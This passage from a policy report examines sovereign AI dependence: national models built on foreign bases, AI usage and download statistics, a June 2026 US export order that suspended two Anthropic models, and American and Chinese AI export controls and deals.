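A government that wants its own language model can train one from scratch or adapt an open-weight model to local languages. About 40 percent of the model projects in the index now start from scratch. About two-thirds of the resulting models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the Swiss model Apertus, and its version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

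Most of the adapted models have an American base. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counted 36 disclosed uses of a base model as of January 2026, of which 14 were Llama and 5 were Alibaba's Qwen. But Qwen was gaining, with one new national project built on it in each quarter of 2025, while CNAS still counted 14 projects using Llama in the summer of 2026. Meta may not release many open successors to Llama, since it has judged its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form. Alibaba has hinted that it may become more closed too.

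National and government-backed models that use Qwen include:

- K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates, a reasoning model that a state university and the technology company G42 released in September 2025;
- SEA-LION in Singapore, which covers Southeast Asian languages;
- OpenThaiGPT in Thailand; and
- Sunflower in Uganda, which covers dozens of local languages.

CNAS also lists a Qwen-based project in Egypt. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM received direct technical help from another Chinese company, 01.AI, and reportedly uses a Chinese model that isn't public.

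Several of these countries are close American partners. The UAE's K2-Think came out months after the country announced a huge data centre with American companies, so the UAE was relying on both American hardware and a Chinese base model.

### How many people use AI, and whose

Microsoft publishes the widest survey of AI use, covering 147 economies. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI. The method starts with anonymous usage records from Microsoft's own products and adjusts for people who use other devices or phones, for internet access and for population.

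Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts that share at 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4 percent in Singapore and 47.8 percent in France. iAfrica, citing the same research, reports 10.1 percent for Nigeria and 8.7 percent for Kenya. The average for rich countries was 27.5 percent. These estimates come from a model and are probably least reliable where few people own a Windows computer.

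Adoption rates don't show which country's AI people use, but Microsoft has published DeepSeek's share by country. At the end of 2025, that share was 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and about 43 percent in Russia, according to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in any of these countries, so DeepSeek's high share there is weak evidence of what users would choose in an open market.

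Africa is a better test, because American chatbots are available in most of the continent. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek use there is two to four times higher than elsewhere. The chatbot is free, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) also attributes its popularity to promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Microsoft sells competing products, so it has some interest in presenting DeepSeek as a geopolitical challenge. Its usage records probably miss people using other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's weights.

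Anthropic's Economic Index gives a different ranking because it covers only Claude, Anthropic's own model. Its September 2025 edition analysed about a million conversations and divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6 and India 0.27, though India ranked second in total use, after the United States. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the index doesn't measure what Chinese users prefer. Programmers are also heavily overrepresented among Claude's users.

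Both companies find that richer countries use more AI, so by the formula for the cost of losing supply, those countries would lose more if they were cut off. Kenya could get all its AI from a single foreign company and still be less exposed today than the United Arab Emirates.

### Downloads

Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, counts downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) analysed these records and found that Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 percent for American developers' models. Individuals and community groups accounted for much of the rest, and many of them publish modified versions of larger companies' models.

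Download counts are a poor measure of use. An automated test may download the same file thousands of times, while a bank that downloads a model once may use it to serve millions of customers. Small models also get many downloads because hobbyists can run them on a laptop. Hugging Face's public counts don't show where the downloaders are, so they can't be used to determine which countries import Chinese models.

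### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American marketplace that lets developers use hundreds of models through a single connection. It measures traffic in tokens, which are short pieces of text. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens and found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 percent of weekly traffic in the year to November 2025. Three months later, reports put the Chinese share at 61 percent.

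Sources differ on what the 61 percent figure measures. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) gives it as a share of all tokens, but others give it as a share of the leading models' traffic only. The difference can be large. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that in the week to 22 November 2026, the six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones handled 19 trillion. Those six models therefore had 85 percent of the top nine's traffic, but 53 percent of the 210 trillion tokens handled by the whole platform that week.

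The true Chinese share of all traffic is probably about two-thirds, since some of the models outside the top nine are Chinese too. Akimitsu gives 66 percent for July 2026. A rough calculation for November comes out close to that:

1. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models at 78 percent of tokens in the week of 23 November.
2. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, adds that seven Chinese developers supplied 87 percent of open-weight tokens over the final eight weeks.
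3. Multiplying the two gives 68 percent.

Unlike typical AI users, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who can compare prices and change models easily. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, 83 percent of the tokens were in English. Yicai Global points out that the platform's figures leave out consumer apps, models that companies run on their own machines, and anything customers buy directly from a model's maker or a cloud company. A large bank with a contract for Claude or GPT would probably not show up, and neither would most people who use ChatGPT on their phones.

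Counting tokens also gives great weight to agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task. In October 2026 the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request that OpenRouter classed as human. By November agents sent 79 percent of all tokens but made only 21 percent of requests. An agent that rereads the same files a hundred times greatly increases the token count of whichever cheap model it uses.

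Closed models, most of them American, still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform. If they handle 22 percent of the tokens, a token from a closed model costs on average about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Customers seem to use Chinese models for routine work and pay for American ones when quality matters more.

American companies also use Chinese models. In July 2026 they sent about 58 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to them, three times the share in mid-January, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese news item based on the platform's data. By this measure the United States is a major importer of Chinese AI. But anyone can host an open-weight model, and 131 companies now serve models through OpenRouter. An Indian developer may use a Chinese model running on a computer in Virginia, in which case the weights come from China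 and the computing from the United States.

### Facial recognition before the chatbots

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the most careful study of trade in AI applications, though it covers an older technology. It documents 1,636 AI export deals to 136 countries between 2008 and 2021. Wired reported in January 2023 that Chinese companies had 201 of the deals involving facial recognition and American companies had 128. For AI of all kinds the gap was smaller, with 250 Chinese deals and 215 American ones.

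The economists tested whether autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Such countries might buy more of everything from China because of loans, diplomatic ties or price, so the economists made the same comparison for other advanced technologies from China and for AI from the United States. The bias towards autocratic buyers appeared only in Chinese AI, so general closeness to China can't easily explain it.

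They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and that the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, since a government that has decided to crack down may buy it and weaken the courts at the same time. Counting deals also gives a trial at one airport as much weight as a system for a whole country.

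The data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The United States put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance companies on its trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2022 it barred new Hikvision and Dahua equipment from its own market. A police force can now download an open-weight model that describes what is happening in a video, without a deal that any exporter would report. The study is good evidence that Chinese suppliers found a market among autocracies, but it can't show who supplies such governments in 2026.

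### Heavy use and easy replacement

An American company that sends most of its tokens to DeepSeek uses Chinese AI heavily but hardly depends on it. The company can switch to another model by changing a line of code and then spending perhaps a week testing the results, though its bill might go up.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that most people who try a model on OpenRouter soon leave it, but that a few early groups stay much longer. About 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. The researchers think these customers had a problem that no earlier model could solve, and built their systems around the first one that could. That would create dependence, though most people even in this group had left by the fifth month. Some of those who left may have kept using Claude directly through Anthropic.

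National models also seem fairly easy to move from one base model to another. SEA-LION's developers have built versions on Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen, and they own the collection of Southeast Asian text that makes the model useful. Losing future versions of Qwen would be inconvenient for Singapore, but it could still build on other models.

Data centres and chips are hard to replace. A ministry that wants to leave a foreign cloud company has to move its records, rewrite software and find another provider with spare capacity, which can easily take a year or more. American-designed chips have almost no substitute at large scale. Richardson and colleagues found them in every AI project that disclosed its chips. Dependence is therefore probably greatest in hardware, which the usage figures don't measure.

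Belarus shows how access to AI services, model weights and chips interacts. DeepSeek accounts for more than half of the country's AI use, and the leading American services are unavailable there. If DeepSeek shut its free chatbot, Belarusians could legally download the weights and run the model themselves. But serving the whole country would require many advanced chips, which American export controls forbid companies to sell to Belarus.

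## Interrupted supply: what happened when access was cut

In June 2026, a US government order took two of the most capable AI models offline worldwide for almost three weeks. It is the clearest case so far of a producer state cutting off a frontier model, and it shows that a government can do so in an evening. It is weaker evidence of how much users depend on such models, because the public had been using the better-known one for only three days. It also provides little evidence of how much influence a cutoff gives a state over foreign governments, because the US government made its demands of an American company.

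### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. Companies and agencies in that programme use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

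Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its two top models, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers also share one cloud service, which made a selective block impractical. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.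 Its other models stayed online.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected users and to its own foreign staff. The approved companies and agencies were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5.

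### Export law and a running service

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

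Applying export law to a model in use was new. Export law can cover software and technical data, but Tech Policy Press observes that its rules assume one party makes a distinct transfer of an identifiable item to another. When someone in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers and only the answer crosses the border.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether access to the model counts as an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. To bar foreign residents from Fable 5, the Commerce Department would therefore have to show that using the model releases its technology. But the department's 2016 guidance held that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology, and the department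 has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. A skilled programmer can do this with much effort, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the running version as a release.

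Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order easier to defend because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained what someone needs to build a cyberattack tool. That argument supports blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

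The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, although the order applied to nationals of every country. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had much chance to rule on the case.

These doubts about the law didn't help foreign customers, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours. A bank in Frankfurt that wanted its access back would have had to wait for an American court. Woodward and Rogoyski add that companies' plans for supplier failure hadn't allowed for a case in which the supplier was working normally but had no power to fix the problem.

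### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Its main evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. IAPP reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another article in Tech Policy Press mentions another motive, the suspicion that groups in China could reach advanced American models and use them against American infrastructure.

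Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

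Anthropic later found in its own tests that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws in Amazon's report. If so, the order denied foreign attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Foreign governments also had to judge whether the order was really about security or about a feud with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that officials reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable capabilities. But later that month OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, which a feud with Anthropic can't easily explain.

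### Allies, customers and rival suppliers

After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that leaders at the G7 summit in Évian discussed an arrangement for "trusted partners" that would get around the block.

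Some Europeans thought the alarm excessive. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. American customers also lost access, which supports his view that the order was not aimed at allies. But a European hospital that loses a service suffers the same harm whether or not Washington intended it, and an ally can do little to prevent a cut-off unrelated to its own conduct.

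European companies mostly presented the order as a reason to keep several suppliers. At the VivaTech conference in Paris the following week, managers from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the data-analysis company ChapsVision said they already combined American, Chinese and European models, according to 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Reuters. Siemens used China's DeepSeek and Qwen alongside an open Nvidia model. Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home.

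These companies are unlikely to have assembled such a mix within days of the order, so their statements are better evidence of earlier caution than of a response to the order. Cost was another reason to diversify. Renault said rising AI bills were making it adjust its strategy. Gordon (2026) gives the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

Rival suppliers reacted quickly. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. The advertising was probably a response to the order, but training a frontier-class model takes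 much longer than a day, so Z.ai would presumably have released GLM-5.2 around the same time anyway, with a different sales pitch.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the ban shut most American laboratories' engineers out of their own best models, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because the legal definition of a foreign national excludes citizens and permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Rozenshtein makes the narrower point that the order could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem.

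### How much users lost

How much customers lost when access was cut depended on their best substitute, which for most Fable 5 customers was whatever they had used on 8 June. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, and neither was far from the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the suspended models into their operations and had to stop mid-task. But Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* fairly points out that three days is too short for customers to come to depend on a product.

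A longer or broader order would have been a harsher test. If Commerce had suspended every Anthropic model, customers would have had to move whole systems to another company. If it had suspended every American frontier model, they would have had to move to Chinese or European models, probably while everyone else was trying to do the same. The June order provides little evidence of the cost of either move, but the formula in the theory section suggests that the cost rises steeply as the remaining supply shrinks.

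### Whether anyone switched

Several writers say the suspension drove customers away. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a loss of trust that will be hard to repair, and CEPA argues that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers. Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on figures from before and after the order.

The OpenRouter figures discussed earlier don't show a clear break in June, because most of the rise in the Chinese share came before the order. American companies also moved towards Chinese models during the first half of the year, which suggests price and quality were enough to cause the shift.

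Government procurement is slower to respond. National AI projects take months to plan and fund, so few of those in the CNAS index's August 2026 count can have been a reaction to an order issued in mid-June. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose between April and August, which is consistent with governments losing confidence in foreign suppliers, but the 2027 figures will be better evidence of whether they are.

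Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after the suspension. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. On those figures, Anthropic added roughly $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so its larger revenue base does not fully explain the slowdown.

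Other explanations fit the slowdown at least as well as a loss of trust does. The timing is consistent with a loss of trust, since nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter and any lasting damage would appear in the third. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to disappointment with several of Anthropic's Opus models, a strong competitor from OpenAI, possible seasonal effects and customers' dislike of Fable's data retention rules, under which Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days. He doesn't list the suspension as a cause, but it is indirectly connected to the retention rules, which Anthropic had introduced to help it catch attempts to bypass Fable's safeguards.

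Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm". According to Business Standard's account, the company's separate warning about "material revenue losses" referred to the events of February, so it is not evidence of lost sales in June. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning there doesn't show that the harm had occurred.

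Investors seem to have considered the risk tolerable. After the controls ended, the forecaster FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's stock market value from about $627 billion to about $720 billion and kept its central estimate near $1.1 trillion. When the company went public in November, the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. But investors were valuing the whole business, which could prosper even if some foreign governments avoided it.

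Kimi K3 makes the comparison even harder. Moonshot announced it on 16 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. A German company that replaced Claude with Kimi K3 in August might have done so because it feared another American order or because it found a good model at a lower price. Comparing August with May would not separate these two reasons.

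A better test would compare foreign customers with American ones in the same industries. Both groups gained access to Kimi K3 at about the same time, but foreign customers had more reason to fear a second order based on nationality. If foreign customers left Anthropic faster than American ones did after June, and the same difference did not appear at suppliers that the US government had left alone, the order would be a likely cause. Anthropic's quarterly totals can't be used for this test because they combine the two groups.

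### An email account in The Hague and a refinery in Gujarat

Two disputes in 2025 involved ordinary office software rather than frontier AI, but they lasted long enough for the users to respond.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that the sanctioned official had been disconnected, but said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. The distinction matters legally, but it probably reassured few of Khan's colleagues, since Washington could sanction them too, and later sanctioned several of the court's judges.

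In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. But the court did not yield to Washington, and in July its judges had refused an Israeli request to withdraw the warrants. Changing office software was a manageable expense for a court with fewer than 2,000 workstations, and giving up a case under pressure would have damaged the institution far more.

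Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns about 49 percent of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company that runs a large refinery in Gujarat. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. A few days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services, although Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required this. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month.

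An importing state's supply can be interrupted by governments other than its supplier's own. European sanctions led Microsoft, an American company, to cut off an Indian company, because Microsoft also does business in Europe and has to consider European law. A ministry that buys American AI may therefore be exposed to several governments' sanctions.

The pressure on Nayara made it more dependent on Russian crude. By August, Reuters reported, it was refining nothing else, because Saudi and Iraqi suppliers had stopped selling to it after the sanctions. The software outage was a small and brief part of this pressure. India's government moved about 1.2 million employees' email accounts to Zoho, an Indian company, but Nayara's trouble doesn't explain the choice of Zoho, which had won that contract in 2023.

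### Controls on chips and weights

Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so the chips never entered the country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice by requiring exporters to obtain a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because the rule controls hardware, which is plainly something that is exported, the Commerce Department avoids much of the legal difficulty it faced in June.

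The effect on Chinese models will take time to appear. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each new Moonshot model were still as close to the leading model at release as it is now, doubling a six-month interval would leave its users up to six months further behind just before each release. Those users include companies and governments in countries that the US government does not want to punish, and they would still get good models, but later.

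On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published its own draft controls on 23 AI technologies, some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance while the ministry prepares the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

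The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using China's models as a service but would control the transfer of the technology itself. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which stopped people from using a model whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. For importing states, the Chinese draft protects the kind of access that is easier to withdraw.

No one has yet lost access to a model because of the draft, and the exemption for public technology would keep existing open weights available, but future releases are at risk. Compliance Week points out that China has had rules on releasing models since 2023 and could control whether weights cross its borders by adding little to them. Woodward and Rogoyski report analysts' warning that Beijing might restrict later models if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

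In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, Americans debated whether the US government should restrict Chinese open-weight models. In this case, the buying country's government would interrupt supply. It could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models, but it couldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded. A ban on hosting would affect American companies first, since many of them already relied on Chinese models for routine work. It would also affect foreigners who use Chinese models on American servers. An Indian developer, for example, would lose access and need to find another host.

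### What the governments got in return

The concessions Washington won in June came from Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and a share of its computing power for research. In *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Stanciuc (2026) says the company made such commitments in exchange for the end of the licence requirement. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems.

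This fits Clayton and colleagues' argument that firms are often easier to coerce than governments. But the chain of claims requires a change in what an importing state does, and this wasn't one. There is no sign that Commerce asked Paris, Tokyo or Ottawa for anything during the suspension. Those governments couldn't have ended the suspension by conceding, so the fact that they didn't concede isn't evidence that they would have resisted.

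The other cases are not much better as tests. The court in The Hague refused to give way, but losing one email account was a weak threat. Nayara could not quickly change its owners. The November rule aims to deny Chinese laboratories computing power, so its success will depend on whether their progress slows, not on whether Beijing agrees to anything.

Interruptions are also a biased sample of how suppliers use dependence. A supplier whose threat succeeds has no reason to carry it out, so the most effective uses never appear in a list of cut-offs. In 2025, Malaysia retracted its Chinese-built "sovereign AI" within a day, without any interruption of supply. The recorded cut-offs are disproportionately cases where the supplier never made a demand or its demand had already failed.

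The June suspension may still change future bargaining. According to Noqta, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter lifting the controls that they could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign governments therefore have written notice that access could be cut again, and the "trusted partners" arrangement discussed at Évian is one attempt to solve that problem. If Washington ever draws up a list of trusted partners, the conditions for joining will be better evidence of influence than anything that happened during the suspension.

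## Deals: what sellers ask and what buyers get

Since 2025 the United States has made AI deals with three Gulf states. The Gulf states promise large investments and accept tighter security rules, while American companies get to use much of the hardware. China asks for less in advance but has few chips to sell. Neither country has visibly changed a buyer's foreign policy through such deals, although the Abu Dhabi company G42 gave up its Chinese equipment to get American chips.

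### Control, diffusion or leverage

In December 2024 Winter-Levy sorted American views on AI exports into three strategies, which he called control, diffusion and leverage.

Under a strategy of control, Washington would keep advanced chips, large clusters and frontier model weights within a small group of countries. The group would include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, along with allies important to the chip industry, such as Japan and the Netherlands. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Supporters fear that a host government could steal weights from a data centre in its territory. Winter-Levy notes that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014–15. Supporters also think that a race among four or five countries would leave less room for safety testing than a race between two. They often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years,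 which would make even a short delay for rivals valuable. The main objection is that control works only while nobody else can supply the chips, and excluded countries have a strong reason to help China supply them.

Diffusion means selling American AI widely and quickly. Customers who have built on one company's cloud find it expensive to leave, so the first company to reach a market has an advantage. Some supporters also argue that models spread their makers' political values abroad. Supporters tend to expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, which would make a lead of a few months unimportant. But if they are wrong about the pace, the United States will have put powerful technology where its rivals can reach it. Many companies that favour diffusion also profit from it.

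Leverage means trading access for concessions. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, and the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe wanted to ask only for AI security measures, such as guarding model weights and reporting incidents. Others would ask buyers to drop Huawei, change their votes at the United Nations or host American forces. The strategy requires America to keep its hold on advanced chips long enough to bargain with it, but doesn't depend on a particular view of how fast AI will improve. Its weakness is that Washington has to judge correctly what its chips are worth to each buyer, since it could waste its advantage by asking too little or lose the customer by asking too much. Bargaining is also slow. Microsoft complained about the wait for licences for its partnership with G42, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China cited the delays as proof that America was an unreliable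 partner.

### The three-tier framework and its withdrawal

Despite its name, the AI Diffusion Framework that the Biden administration published in January 2025 was mostly a mixture of control and leverage. It put countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries had a default limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. A government could double this by signing a security agreement with Washington, and individual companies could qualify for more.
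- China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.

American cloud companies could build in the middle tier without using up a country's quota, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The framework also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

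One industry source had warned Winter-Levy that national chip quotas would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much America trusted each country. The framework created such a ranking, with only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier. Poland and Israel were among the friendly countries left out of that tier.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it and promised a replacement. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that there would be no replacement, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, formally repealed the framework in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau notes there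 that it never enforced the framework.

The United States still ranks countries after the repeal, though. The same November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the requirement by reporting what they ship. The department can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include import restrictions. A government's access now depends more on its current relationship with Washington than it did under the old framework, when it could look up its quota.

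### How the American SI Exports Program works

President Trump's Executive Order 14320, of 23 July 2025, moved policy towards spreading American AI abroad. It created the American AI Exports Program to promote full-stack AI packages in other countries. The government has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's new term for AI.

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported a slow start, with delays and some confusion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) said that groups of companies could apply during the 90 days from 1 April 2026, and described two kinds of group. A pre-set consortium has to supply every layer of a full-stack package, including data labelling and applications for particular sectors. An on-demand consortium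 forms around one foreign opportunity and supplies only the layers that the deal needs.

The Commerce Secretary selects the winning consortia after consulting the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, American officials then present each pre-set package abroad as a standing offer. American diplomats lobby for the companies, which also get priority in export-licence reviews and in access to federal credit programmes, though they still have to obtain the licence and qualify for the loan.

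The department received 78 applications, as it announced in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It named the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026, according to Stan's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The on-demand phase opened for applications on 30 November.

One of the 33 comes from Salesforce, a large American maker of business software. It combines Salesforce's cloud system, data tools and models with models from other companies. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. It illustrates Winter-Levy and Tawil's complaint that Washington is backing deals the industry would pursue anyway. A company with that many government customers can presumably find another without an embassy's help. The department's March announcement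 describes no test of whether a sale needs official support.

In a U.S. Department of Commerce release, Under Secretary William Kimmitt argues that the programme supports well-paid American jobs and gets other countries to build on American technology and standards. Those benefits would justify some support even for established exporters, but they don't show that the support changes what those exporters sell. A better reply to the critics is that credit could make a difference in poor countries. In their review of data centres, Richardson and colleagues found countries in Africa and South Asia where Chinese companies were the only foreign operators that had invested. The critics are right if the 33 packages sell mostly to Japan and Germany, but sales in Kenya or Bangladesh that use American government loans would be evidence for the programme.

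Another problem is that nearly all the official support goes to the seller. A foreign ministry that buys a package gets no promise that Washington won't suspend part of it, as it suspended Fable 5 in June. The full-stack requirement may make buyers more cautious, because they must take every layer from companies under one government. On-demand deals could avoid this by supplying, for example, chips and security for a model the buyer already has.

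### Terms in the Gulf

The Gulf states are the best test of leverage so far, because they wanted a product with almost no substitute and had a lot to offer in return.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
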